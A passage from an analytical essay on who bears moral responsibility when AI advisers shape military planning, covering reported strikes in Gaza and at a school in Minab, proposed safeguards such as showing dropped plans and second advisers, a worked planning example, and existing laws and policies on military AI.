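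Armies often attribute civilian deaths to a few "bad apples" who killed deliberately, or to soldiers who broke down under stress. Devitt adds "cooked apples", good soldiers in a job that nobody could do well. An officer who must approve a plan every two minutes, using software she cannot question, is a cooked apple even if no plan has gone wrong yet. When one does, other people may blame her unfairly, or she may blame herself and suffer what psychologists call moral injury. Devitt also warns that officers may instead stop feeling responsible for anything.

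To find such jobs early, Devitt proposes adding questions to an established interview method in which people go back through a decision step by step. The questions cover three subjects:

- **Responsibility:** at which points the officer felt responsible for the decision, at which she did not, and how she worked out which person or system was responsible.
- **Agency:** where she felt free to apply her own considerations, and precisely when she stopped feeling free.
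- **Capability:** where she felt she had the skill and knowledge to decide, and where she did not.

The interviewer also asks what caused the feeling in each case. If six planners all said that they felt responsible until the shortlist of plans appeared, and that afterwards they were only choosing among the options it gave them, the army would know to look for the problem at that step. Devitt would combine the interviews with existing tests of how well people understand their situation.

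The questions measure how responsible officers feel, which can be misleading. A careless officer may feel blameless, and a careful one may feel guilty about deaths she could not have prevented. Devitt proposes the questions but does not report a trial of them. They would be most useful if the army compared the answers with its own rules. If the rules name an officer as the person who decides, but she says she never felt able to, the army has found a likely crumple zone before anyone is hurt.

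### Developers, buyers and superiors

Blaming only the nearest person is unfair partly because many others contribute to an AI adviser's advice. The information ethicist Helen Nissenbaum described this problem in ordinary computing in 1996. As Devitt summarises her, accountability suffers because many people work on a system, they treat bugs as normal, users can blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it.

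A sensible response is to work out what each of these people had a duty to do. A developer should tell buyers what the software does not check. A buyer should test it on the kind of decision it will inform. A superior should give the staff enough time to use it properly. Someone should also be responsible for the value weights used to score a plan. The commander still has to judge the plan she is given.

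Simpson describes this as responsibility moving from commanders to institutions, which makes it sound like a fixed amount to be divided, but more than one person can deserve full blame for the same decision. If the buyer never tested the AI adviser and the commander never read the plan, neither failure makes the other less serious. Spreading duties widely still carries a risk, because each person may assume that somebody else has done the checking.

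Erskine and Miller warn that political and military leaders may see human qualities in AI systems, wrongly believe that the systems can bear responsibility, and so excuse themselves. Filler cites Erskine's view that a leader who treats the machine's output as a verdict has abdicated her responsibility instead of delegating a task. A general who delegates a decision to a colonel can ask the colonel to explain it, and can dismiss him. Software can produce an explanation but cannot be held accountable for the decision, so a prime minister who says that the system left her no choice has not identified anyone else who must answer for the war.

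### The reported cases: Gaza

All the public evidence about responsibility for real decisions comes from targeting, so it applies to planning only by analogy.

Israel's use of Lavender to recommend targets in Gaza is well established, but how people used the recommendations is disputed. Kahn and colleagues doubt the early reports that checks lasted only seconds. If those reports are accurate, the operators resembled the woman holding down the button.

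If the early reports are right, the operators' approval meant little, and the main responsibility belongs to whoever set that pace. On Kahn and colleagues' account, it belongs to the commanders who chose how much confidence to require in an identification. If they chose a level at which one identification in twenty was wrong, they accepted about 50 mistakes in every 1,000, whether or not they knew any of the victims' names. Both accounts place much of the responsibility above the operator, and under either one, somebody could answer for every harm. The operators would still have to answer for any mistake they noticed and let through.

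### The reported cases: the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, at least one US missile hit a primary school in Minab, according to an Associated Press reconstruction (2026). Reported death tolls range from just over 150 to about 180, and most of the dead were children. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that the school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval installation. The school had been inside the compound until a wall was built between 2013 and 2016.

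The evidence is strongest for a failure of ordinary record-keeping. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a tool not linked to the official target database. Other staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. These details come from a Los Angeles Times investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

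AI's role in the wider campaign is also established. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. But Maven's importance to the campaign does not show that it was used in any particular strike.

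The claim that AI contributed to this strike comes from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation. According to an October 2026 Bloomberg report, they said some staff at US Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays this account along with a denial from Palantir, which makes Maven. The company said that other people were responsible for the data in the system and for spotting faults in the intelligence, and that no evidence pointed to a failure of its software. A source told Bloomberg that Palantir had since built tools to flag problems that human reviewers might have missed.

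In March, former military officials had given a seemingly opposite explanation in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The two accounts are compatible, since people may have left an old entry in the database and others may then have expected the software to catch it. In that case, asking whether humans or AI were to blame obscures the more useful question of who was supposed to check the age of the intelligence.

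Nobody outside the investigation knows whether Maven proposed the school as a target or how highly it ranked the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* acknowledges that the published reporting does not establish that an AI system chose the school. It is also unclear whether anyone carried out the optional vetting of the intelligence behind the target. Central Command declined to comment when reporters asked in March whether AI had played a role (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

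On these facts, the Minab strike does not create a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, because it did not require a machine to do something that nobody could foresee. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, flagged long-standing deficiencies in the target database. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg also mentioned cuts to the staff who protect civilians and an order for an overwhelming assault, which left less time to finalise targets.

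How blame should be shared depends partly on what the staff had been told about Maven. If they had been taught that it did not check the age of intelligence, those who relied on it to do so were negligent. If nobody had told them, much of the blame moves to the people who bought and deployed the system. A finding of "over-reliance on AI" that blamed only junior staff and ignored the cuts and the deadline would make those staff a moral crumple zone.

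Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. His statement identifies who is accountable, but it does not show that those people had a real chance to notice the school. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

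The aftermath also tests Filler's hopes for audit trails. The Associated Press reported that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit, and Egypt Independent reported that investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* recounts that President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he was not certain, then said he would accept the investigation's results. In October, advisers to the defence secretary were planning to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Investigators could evidently trace much of what happened. Filler is right that traceability is different from accountability, but his argument depends on someone having the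 power to make leaders answer for what the records contain.

A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and at a second site. Its report is not binding. The finding concerns the state, so it does not establish which individuals are guilty.

The mistake at Minab concerned one building, and anyone with a recent photograph could have corrected it. A planner's decisions are harder to trace, because a campaign plan causes harm through hundreds of later decisions by other people, few of whom will know which parts of the plan came from software. But the order for an overwhelming assault was itself a planning decision, and no report suggests that an AI adviser recommended it. If one had, the commander who approved the order would have to answer for the checks it left no time to make, even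 though the school was not named in her plan.

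## Designs meant to keep moral judgement with the planner

Several writers want to design the AI adviser, or the procedure for using it, so that a human makes the moral judgement before the order goes out, because an inquiry can settle who was responsible only after people have died. These writers support their designs mostly with argument. The experiments test only single measures, such as asking for the planner's own view before she sees the advice.

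### The option generator

French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, would let AI generate options but never choose among them. The software must always offer more than one course of action, because they think offering only one makes the software an authority. When there is time, it also lists the advantages and drawbacks of each. It may remind soldiers of the law and the rules of engagement, but people must interpret these and stay free to decide that a lawful act is wrong.

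The design is meant to help people under stress, who may see only what is in front of them or believe they have only two choices. French and Lindsay's example is Haditha in Iraq, where US Marines killed 24 unarmed civilians in November 2005 after a bomb killed a marine. Two researchers who studied a single minute of the incident found that the marines had missed visual cues, such as a civilian car riding too high to be full of weapons and explosives. French and Lindsay imagine software that reports "Apparent civilian car detected. Not carrying a heavy load" and leaves the marines to decide what to do.

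Such an adviser could help people notice what is at stake and give them real alternatives, but it would help them less with weighing values. French and Lindsay say that programmers would have to settle how the software balances tactical, operational and strategic objectives when it generates options, so some of the weighing would be done before planners see the options. The software could also satisfy the rule against offering a single option by listing three routes through the same town, or one sensible plan and two that no officer would choose. A better rule would require the options to differ in something morally important, such as who bears the risk.

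Keeping the information neutral is also hard. One proposed reminder to soldiers states that civilians are probably present, that the rules forbid firing unless fired upon, and that nobody has fired. This could well stop a massacre. But the software has applied the rules to the facts, a step French and Lindsay wanted to leave to people. And if its sensors have missed the gunfire, the reminder could get soldiers killed.

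French and Lindsay contrast this calming role with the 1988 shooting down of the Iranian airliner. In their account, the *Vincennes*' computer misidentified the aircraft as a fighter and the crew deferred to it. If Kahn and colleagues are right that the crew overruled a correct identification, a calm message on a screen might not have stopped them either, unless someone had the job of making the captain answer it.

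### The ethical assistant

*An Ethically Assisted Future*, Robinson's thesis at the US Naval War College, proposes an adviser for strategists that compares a strategy with the values it is supposed to serve. The strategist first enters her values and limits, such as how many civilian deaths she would accept from strikes, or whether she would accept causing a famine in a third country. The adviser also has models of how enemies, allies and neutral states judge such harms. It forecasts a range of outcomes and marks the points where the strategy is most likely to conflict with her values, and she decides what to do about them.

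The assistant keeps working after the war starts, comparing events with the values entered at the beginning. Robinson thinks this matters because war changes what people will accept. A winning side starts to want more, and a side that has suffered heavy losses may want revenge by means it once thought wrong. Giubilini and Savulescu's artificial moral advisor also starts from its user's values, but it would not give advice about killing.

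Robinson applies the idea to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The assistant would have pointed out that the United States and the UN had not intervened over earlier uses of chemical weapons, for example during the Iran-Iraq war. The case for invasion therefore showed the world more concern for Western security and oil than for international rules. The assistant would have warned against barring every member of the ruling Baath party from government, because the ban presumed their guilt and left them desperate to support their families. During the occupation, it would have detected that tactically successful raids were helping the insurgents recruit. Robinson does not claim that any of this would have prevented the war.

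The example is less persuasive because Robinson knew how the war had gone when he wrote it. An assistant in 2003 would have worked from the intelligence of 2003, including the false reports about Iraq's weapons. Robinson also says that many prominent people gave warnings, which others often dismissed as party politics. He expects the assistant's warnings to avoid this dismissal because it has no agenda of its own. But the government planning the war would have built it and chosen its values, so critics would have had good reason to doubt its impartiality.

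Officials could also enter noble values they do not hold. Robinson replies that the stated values would then bind them, because others could hold them to account for what they had written. This works only if others can read the entries, and war plans are usually secret.

His suggestion of using several assistants, built differently and based on different ethical frameworks, is more promising. He imagines one strategist who thinks America's identity lies in opposing empires and another who thinks it lies in free markets. They would get different warnings about the same plan and have to explain to each other why, which would help both understand their own reasons. But a busy staff might treat a report of no contradictions as moral approval, even though a strategy can be consistent with bad values.

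### Johnson's framework

Johnson's 2026 framework combines moral exemplars (people whose conduct is worth imitating), firm prohibitions, and the weighing of consequences, so that the adviser does not depend on one moral theory. In the case of the power cut, a prohibition could rule out bombing the hospital's generators, however much that would help the raid. Weighing consequences would mean comparing the risks to patients and aircrew under the remaining plans. Thinking about an exemplar might lead the planner to ask whether an officer she admires would leave the power off for six hours when twenty minutes would do.

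Combining the three kinds of reasoning fixes a fault of the single score, in which enough military gain can outweigh any harm. But somebody has to choose the exemplars, and the commanders whom armies admire for winning did not always show restraint. The three kinds of reasoning will also sometimes disagree. The software should show the planner where they conflict, because if it resolves the disagreement and displays only the result, it has done the weighing that the framework was meant to leave to people.

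Johnson also calls for mandatory ways to override the adviser, training for the particular context, and trust calibration, which means matching people's trust in the adviser to its reliability. A conference paper Johnson presented in June 2026 also proposes logging dissent and measuring how often people override the advice. The log would help a lieutenant who knows that a suspected depot is a bakery, but only if someone reads it before the attack.

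How often an officer overrides an AI adviser is, on its own, a poor measure of her independent judgement. Suppose 5 of the adviser's 100 recommendations are bad. A perfect judge would override those 5. An officer who overrides 5 at random, to look independent, has the same override rate but stops an average of only 0.25 bad recommendations (5 × 0.05). An army should therefore also look at which recommendations its officers override and why.

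### Advance control directives

*Meaningful Human Command* proposes that commanders make the moral judgement in advance, when they are not under time pressure. The chapter borrows the idea from medicine, where patients can record which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves. In an advance control directive, a commander sets out what an autonomous system may do while no human can intervene. She prepares it with lawyers, engineers and other experts, using simulations that slow down fast systems and speed up slow ones so that she can follow their decisions.

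The directive covers nine subjects:

- the system's capabilities
- the conditions in which it may operate
- the missions it may carry out
- the legal obligations
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
- who is responsible for what
- safety procedures
- the recovery of damaged equipment
- the records to keep for later review

The proposal concerns machines that act by themselves, but planners could adapt it to AI advisers. Before a campaign, a commander could bar the software from recommending any plan that cuts a hospital's power for longer than its generators can run, and require it to show her any plan it excludes for this reason. This would let her decide how to weigh the patients' safety while she has time to think about it.

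*Meaningful Human Command* says that advance directives in medicine have had some use, for example with dementia patients, but cites extensive evidence that they fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Conditions near the end of life change quickly, and few conversations go deep enough to cover what may happen. The chapter argues that armies can limit a machine to tasks they can plan for, and that a machine, unlike a patient, will not change its mind. That last difference is partly a disadvantage, because people often change their minds when they learn something. If the hospital has used half its generator fuel since the commander wrote the directive, the old limit will kill patients. A directive therefore needs an expiry date and a named officer who can reopen it.

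The medical comparison also shows that how a directive is made matters as much as whether it is signed. A directive has little moral weight if its author knew only some of the relevant facts or discussed it only once.

### The National Defense University model

In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) match the kind of human engagement to the machine's level of autonomy. Both work at the US National Defense University but write in a personal capacity.

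| Level of autonomy | What the system does | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns, recommends | Interpret and check the outputs |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options, predicts, shapes courses of action | Question the assumptions and the model's logic |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks and adjusts them | Intervene at fixed points and hold regular reviews |
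| 4. Conditional | Chooses and acts within defined missions | Build in ethical limits and lines of accountability |
| 5. High | Acts and adapts by itself in complex settings | Test before use and set limits in doctrine |

Designs meant to keep moral judgement with the planner would include checkpoints where a human must decide before an action escalates beyond a set threshold, outputs that people can understand, and decision logs. Commanders would adjust the system's level of autonomy to the mission, with more human involvement when the risk is higher.

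AI planning advisers belong to the first two levels, where the model is weakest. It relies on officers to question the advice but doesn't specify what would give them the time or the material to do so. Its scale could also suggest that software which cannot act needs the least attention, although an adviser can settle a moral question just by leaving out a plan. Annett and Giordano avoid this mistake by noting that ranking and framing start to shape an officer's view before she deliberates, and that the risk comes from weak human engagement, not from autonomy as such.

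In the first part of the essay, Annett and Giordano describe a paradox in which checking a new tool can use up the time it was meant to save, so armies are tempted to stop checking. They also warn that reports on the results of an operation may pass through the same data systems that informed the decision. Software that predicted few civilian deaths might then also record few, and staff could conclude from that record that the plan had spared civilians.

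### Asking for the planner's view first

A planner who writes down her own judgement before seeing the adviser's can compare the two. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) tested what people do when they can make that comparison. For three months, 62 American cadets worked in a command simulation with an adviser, a talking robot head for 41 of them and a human for the other 21. They then faced a fictional wartime choice with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save the civilians to the reverse.

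Each cadet recorded a choice. The adviser then recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, and 30 of the 62 cadets (48%) changed their answers. The robot and human advisers were about equally influential. Next, the same adviser recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 cadets (93%) changed their answers again. Of the 30, 16 ended with their original choice and 14 with a different one.

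Recording a first view therefore does not stop advice from changing people's moral judgements. The advice contained no new facts, only a reason to weigh the same deaths differently. Changing one's mind for a good reason is part of moral judgement, but most of these cadets shifted their judgements twice in one exercise, in opposite directions, which looks more like following the latest advice. The 93% figure covers only cadets who had already shifted once, so it overstates how changeable the whole group was.

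Everyone who received advice in the experiment had first recorded their own view, so the results cannot show whether recording a view reduces the adviser's influence. Cadets at West Point also answered before receiving advice and seldom followed it when it was wrong, but that study also lacked a group that received advice without answering first. Whether or not it reduces that influence, recording a view leaves evidence when the planner changes her mind, so somebody can ask her why.

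### Showing dropped plans and decisive weights

Planners are unlikely to ask about a plan the software never shows them. French and Lindsay describe a flight-simulator experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka, in which some participants had a computer aid that warned them of problems. When the aid missed a problem, these participants noticed it 59% of the time, while participants without the aid noticed the same problems 97% of the time. If planners behave the same way, an AI adviser should show the plans it has dropped even if nobody asks.

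The adviser cannot usefully display every rejected plan, because a planner who receives three hundred of them is unlikely to read them. It could instead show how many plans each filter removed, along with the removed plan that had the fewest expected civilian deaths and the reason it was removed. This would have revealed the twenty-minute power cut. The display would still miss plans that the software never generated, so someone should also ask the staff what is missing from both lists.

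When a ranking of plans depends on the weights given to different outcomes, the adviser can show which weights would change the ranking. In the example of the three plans for capturing a town, few commanders could judge whether 0.005 is a humane weight for a civilian death. They could more easily judge whether raising the chance of taking the town by five percentage points is worth 25 more deaths, and it would then be clear that the choice was theirs.

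The case for these displays rests on argument and on evidence of what people miss without them. The flight-simulator result shows that people miss things, but not whether the displays would help. A trial would need to test whether planners use the extra information or learn to scroll past it. A planner could also adjust the weight until the plan she already prefers ranks first, which is a reason to log every change.

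### Explanations and stated uncertainty

Telling people that a machine is fallible may not stop them from trusting it too much. Skitka's participants often trusted the computer aid over the other cockpit instruments, even though they knew that the instruments were perfectly accurate and the aid was not.

Giving a plausible reason for a recommendation can make people more likely to follow it when it is wrong. In a small 1992 NASA study described by French and Lindsay, an automated checklist suggested that airline crews in a simulator shut down the first engine because of fire damage. The ordinary instruments showed more severe damage to the second. Three-quarters of the crews with the automated checklist shut down the first engine, compared with a quarter of those with a paper checklist. The crews with the automated checklist also discussed less information before acting. Because the study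 compared two kinds of checklist, it cannot separate the effect of the stated reason from that of the automation.

Soldiers respond to reassurance too, as the West Point cadets did when told that a teammate was thoroughly tested. The explanations in *Black Box Warfare* made personnel less averse to the advice and more thoughtful about it. This helps when the advice is good, but an explanation that lowers resistance to bad advice does harm, so armies should test explanations on wrong recommendations as well as right ones.

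Probabilities can also mislead planners. *Meaningful Human Command* gives the example of a sensor that reports a 95% probability that it has found an enemy truck. The figure describes how well the image fits the model, and an enemy who knows this can produce the same 95% with cardboard cut-outs. A range gives the planner more information than a single figure, but the chapter cites research in which stating uncertainty could delay decisions, because people dislike ambiguity. Training people to handle uncertain information when they were not under pressure later helped them decide faster.

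Some developers already display such figures. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes Athena AI, an Australian targeting tool that identifies people and objects soldiers may not attack. The tool shows users its confidence levels and the probability of blast damage, and its developers want users to learn when to trust it and when to cross-check. One of the paper's authors works for the company that makes Athena, and the paper reports no results on whether users make better decisions with the tool.

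### A second adviser that disagrees

A commander could have a second AI adviser argue against the first. French and Lindsay support this idea with Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, in which a rebellious peer or a competing authority could lead participants to stop obeying orders to do wrong. They think an AI adviser could have a similar effect just by asking whether the soldiers are sure. But Milgram's rebels were people in the same room as the participant, and a line of text from an AI may be easier to ignore.

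The cadets who changed their answers twice are more direct evidence about opposing advice. Such advice certainly influences people, but if it comes second, it may simply replace the first adviser's influence with the second's. *Robots in the moral loop* therefore recommends presenting competing values at the same time. The experiment did not test this, so we don't know whether it produces steadier judgements.

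The second adviser should use a different model and, where possible, different data. Two copies of one model could debate the route through a town at length and both miss that the enemy reserve behind it does not exist. Even a good second adviser can mislead a commander if it is instructed to attack every plan. It will produce a fluent objection whether the plan is sound or terrible, so the commander has to check whether the objection is true.

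### Time to think and freedom to refuse

Protected time is a period in which the adviser produces nothing new and nobody may ask for a decision. Annett and Giordano observe that friction in military work used to force people to pause and reflect, and that AI removes this friction. The NASA crews who talked less also made more mistakes. This suggests that discussion is worth protecting, but it doesn't prove that an imposed pause would have produced a good discussion, since a tired staff may use the time for something else.

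The right to refuse advice without penalty protects the planner's ability to act on her judgement. An army could easily write this right into its procedures, but a commander may still hold refusals against the officers who slowed him down. One practical step is to make refusing no more work than accepting. If an officer must justify a refusal in writing but can accept with one click, the extra work pushes her towards the machine's plan.

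Asking for reasons in both cases also makes it harder to blame the AI, since an officer who accepted a plan has written down why. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre reports the fear that people who can blame a technological aid when something goes wrong will take less care to prevent it. The argument for both rules is about incentives, and an army could test it by comparing headquarters that use the two kinds of form.

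### One planning session

Suppose the enemy has cut off a battalion that is running out of blood for its wounded, and a brigade must get a supply column through to it by dawn. A major leads the planning, and the brigade commander will decide. The briefing starts at 14:00, and the order has to go out by 18:00.

The AI adviser extracts the tasks from the higher command's order. Before it shows any plans, the major sets a written limit that nobody may shell within 300 metres of the town's clinic. As a first view, she also records that she expects to use the valley road past the town and thinks that about ten civilians might die.

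The planning map shows, in dashed lines, an enemy ambush party at a ford upstream. The major opens the note behind the symbol and finds a probability of 60%, based on a single report from two days ago, so she sends a drone to look.

The adviser generates 240 plans and scores each one by taking its chance of arriving by dawn and subtracting 0.01 for every expected death. It shows three plans, plus the dropped plan with the fewest expected civilian deaths. That plan is a night crossing at the ford, which the adviser removed because of the suspected ambush. At 15:20 the drone's pictures show that the ford is empty, so the major puts the plan back.

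| Plan | Chance of arriving by dawn | Expected civilian deaths | Expected soldier deaths | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valley road at dusk | 0.90 | 12 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Ford at night | 0.78 | 1 | 5 | 0.72 |
| Valley road at midnight | 0.84 | 9 | 4 | 0.71 |
| Ridge track | 0.82 | 6 | 6 | 0.70 |

The adviser ranks the valley road at dusk first. Beside the ranking, it shows that this result depends on V, the number of lives that arriving by dawn is worth, which is currently set to 100. Compared with the ford, the valley road has a 0.12 higher chance of success and 2 fewer soldier deaths, but 11 more civilian deaths. The two plans tie when 0.12V + 2 = 11, or V = 75.

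Nobody in the room chose the figure of 100. The major radios the battalion's doctor to ask what will happen if the column is late. He expects four of the wounded to die, though the battalion can otherwise hold out for another day. The valley road's better chance of arriving would save about half a life on average (0.12 × 4 = 0.48). Taking the ford would spare 11 civilians but lead to about two and a half more soldiers' deaths on average. The arithmetic does not settle whether the major may ask that of the soldiers. She decides that she may, because they accepted such risks when they joined and the townspeople did not.

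A second adviser, built on another company's model, displays objections to each leading plan on the same screen. One is that rain may raise the river before the trucks reach the ford. An engineer checks the gauge and says they can cross until about 03:00, so the major moves the crossing forward to midnight. The adviser then produces nothing for fifteen minutes. A captain uses the time to study the photographs and notices a farmhouse beside the track. The major forbids the escort to fire towards it unless someone there fires first.

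The logistics officer still thinks the ford is too dangerous, and the commander reads his objection before deciding. The commander chooses the ford against the adviser's original ranking. He gives his reasons in three sentences, as he would also have had to do for the valley road, and signs the order at 16:43.

| Step | Ordinary work (minutes) | Added by safeguards (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing, limit and first view | 20 | 12 |
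| Map and its sources | 15 | 5 |
| Options and dropped plans | 10 | 8 |
| Comparison, weights and second adviser | 20 | 22 |
| Protected time | 0 | 15 |
| Decision, reasons and order | 30 | 6 |
| Total | 95 | 68 |

The safeguards make the session about 72% longer. The delay does no harm in this example because the column cannot leave before dusk. The example also makes the safeguards look more useful than they usually will be. On most days the plans will have been rightly dropped, and the staff will spend the extra hour confirming the plan they would have chosen anyway.

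If the order had been due at 15:45, the ordinary work would have left only ten minutes for safeguards. The major could have written her limit in a directive weeks earlier and used the ten minutes to look at the dropped plans and send the drone. She would have found the ford but had no time to call the doctor, and the valley road would still have ranked first.

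## Rules and institutions that govern AI advice

An army could order all its planners to work as the major did, but few existing rules on military AI are that specific, and the best-known ones concern weapons. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that rules should name the type of system they cover, because a criticism of one type often does not apply to another. For example, a rule that stops a drone from firing without permission does not help a planner whose AI adviser has left out a route.

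| Rule | Does it cover planning advisers? | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Yes, through the person who uses the advice | Binding law |
| US ethical principles for AI (2020) | Yes | Department policy |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | No, except where software is part of a weapon | Binding inside the department |
| British instruction JSP 936 (2024) | Yes | Binding inside the ministry |
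| NATO principles of responsible use (2021) | Yes | Political commitment |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Yes, explicitly | Political commitment |
| REAIM summit documents (2023 to 2026) | Yes | Political commitment |
| UN General Assembly resolutions (from 2024) | Yes | Recommendation |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | No | Negotiation |

### Duties that stay with the planner

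The law of armed conflict has no rules specific to AI advisers, but it covers every attack they help to plan. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so they fall on the staff officer who drafts the plan as well as on the commander who signs it. The United States has not joined the Protocol, though it accepts many of the rules as customary law. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual takes the view that the rules on attacks bind people and not their weapons, and the same must be true of software that only gives advice. Besides refusing attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm and minimising the harm from the rest, planners and commanders must:

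- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective
- choose, among targets that offer a similar advantage, the one that endangers civilians least
- cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive
- warn civilians when circumstances permit

An AI adviser can inform each of these steps by listing the buildings near a target, estimating how many people an attack would kill at different hours and reporting that a convoy of refugees has entered the area. But a person still has to judge whether the harm is excessive, and is legally responsible for that judgement even if she copied it from the AI.

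An AI adviser may also increase what the law requires of a commander. Checking forty buildings against recent photographs might not be feasible for a captain with ten minutes, but if software can do it in one minute, she can no longer say that she had no time. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, trying the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, asked what a reasonably well-informed person, making reasonable use of the information available, would have expected. By that standard, a commander who never opens her adviser's warning about a shelter would find it hard to defend an attack on it.

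A separate body of law governs when states may resort to force. The UN Charter allows a state to defend itself against an armed attack, and many lawyers extend this to an imminent attack. A forecast that a neighbour will probably attack within ten days is relevant evidence, but ministers would still have to decide whether the attack is imminent and whether only force can stop it.

### National policies

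The Pentagon's 2020 principles require its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for how they use it. This requirement clearly covers a planner with an AI adviser, but it sets no standard for deciding whether ninety seconds is enough time to review a plan.

Directive 3000.09 is more demanding. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Software that proposes a whole campaign needs no such review, so a small drone that picks its own target could get more scrutiny from senior officials than the software that recommended the offensive.

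The main change of 2026 concerned suppliers. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy memorandum with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In the memorandum, he told officials to include "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services, including those for planning advisers. The instruction removes limits that a supplier might have placed on planners' work, but it leaves the law and the department's own rules in place and gives planners no new duty.

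Britain has gone furthest in turning principles into procedure. Its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, sets out five principles, including human-centricity and understanding. JSP 936, issued in November 2024, gives the armed forces instructions for applying such principles to all kinds of AI. Project teams must assess ethical risks, and each major organisation in the ministry must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. Most of this work falls on the people who build and buy an AI adviser, so it could improve the advice without changing how planners use it.

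NATO's six principles for the use of AI, adopted in 2021, include lawfulness, explainability and bias mitigation. The allies revised the strategy containing them in 2024 but left each state to apply the principles to its own forces. Members of a multinational staff could therefore use the same AI adviser under different national instructions.

China's main statements are papers it submitted to the UN in 2021 and 2022. They call for human control of relevant weapon systems and for prudence in the military use of AI. China addressed them to other governments, and they include little about what a Chinese staff officer must do before approving an AI-generated plan.

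### Declarations and talks

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is the international text most applicable to AI systems that advise planners. It explicitly covers decision-support systems, and more than fifty states have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. Endorsing states commit to training the people who use military AI or approve its use, so that they understand its limits and can "mitigate the risk of automation bias".

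The Declaration leaves the method of training to each state, so a state could meet its training commitment with an hour's lecture. That might do harm if a little knowledge of AI makes officers over-rely on it, as Horowitz and Kahn's survey suggests. It would be better to test whether officers catch planted errors after the training.

The REAIM summits, on responsible AI in the military domain, have struggled to keep the support of the largest powers. Both the United States and China endorsed a general call to action at The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the more detailed blueprint agreed in Seoul in 2024. In A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present backed the closing document, but the United States and China did not. *Responsible by Design*, a non-binding report that the summits' Global Commission published in September 2025, recommends that states build legal and ethical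 requirements into a system from the beginning instead of adding them just before use.

The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024. It covers more than weapons, but mainly asks governments for their views and encourages further discussion. The older talks in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, are about autonomous weapons. They work by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. Their mandate ran to the convention's review conference in November 2026. Even a strong treaty from these talks would not cover an AI adviser whose plan a human carries out.

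### Nuclear weapons

In 2022 the United States said it would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. The word "informing" extends the commitment beyond the launch to warnings and forecasts, including AI advice. The American defence authorisation act for 2025 is narrower on this point, because it refers to positive human action in *executing* the president's decisions.

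Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the two countries' first joint statement of this kind, and it includes no way to verify compliance. It also allows extensive machine advice. A president who has six minutes to decide whether to follow software's advice to launch still controls the decision under any of these wordings. The 2022 formula is slightly stricter because it also requires a human to take part in preparing the advice, but an analyst who forwards the forecast unread might meet that requirement.

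In 2025 the General Assembly also passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, without the support of the United States or Russia. So these two governments, which have the most warheads, have accepted the principle mainly in their own statements.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A major 2026 conflict over moral limits on military AI began with a contract for Anthropic's Claude. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under looser terms than commercial customers get. The terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

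In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. In January its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Pentagon that Anthropic based the limits on its knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and did not mean to second-guess military expertise. Anthropic also argued that surveillance law was not written with AI in mind, and that dropping the limits would contradict its values. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

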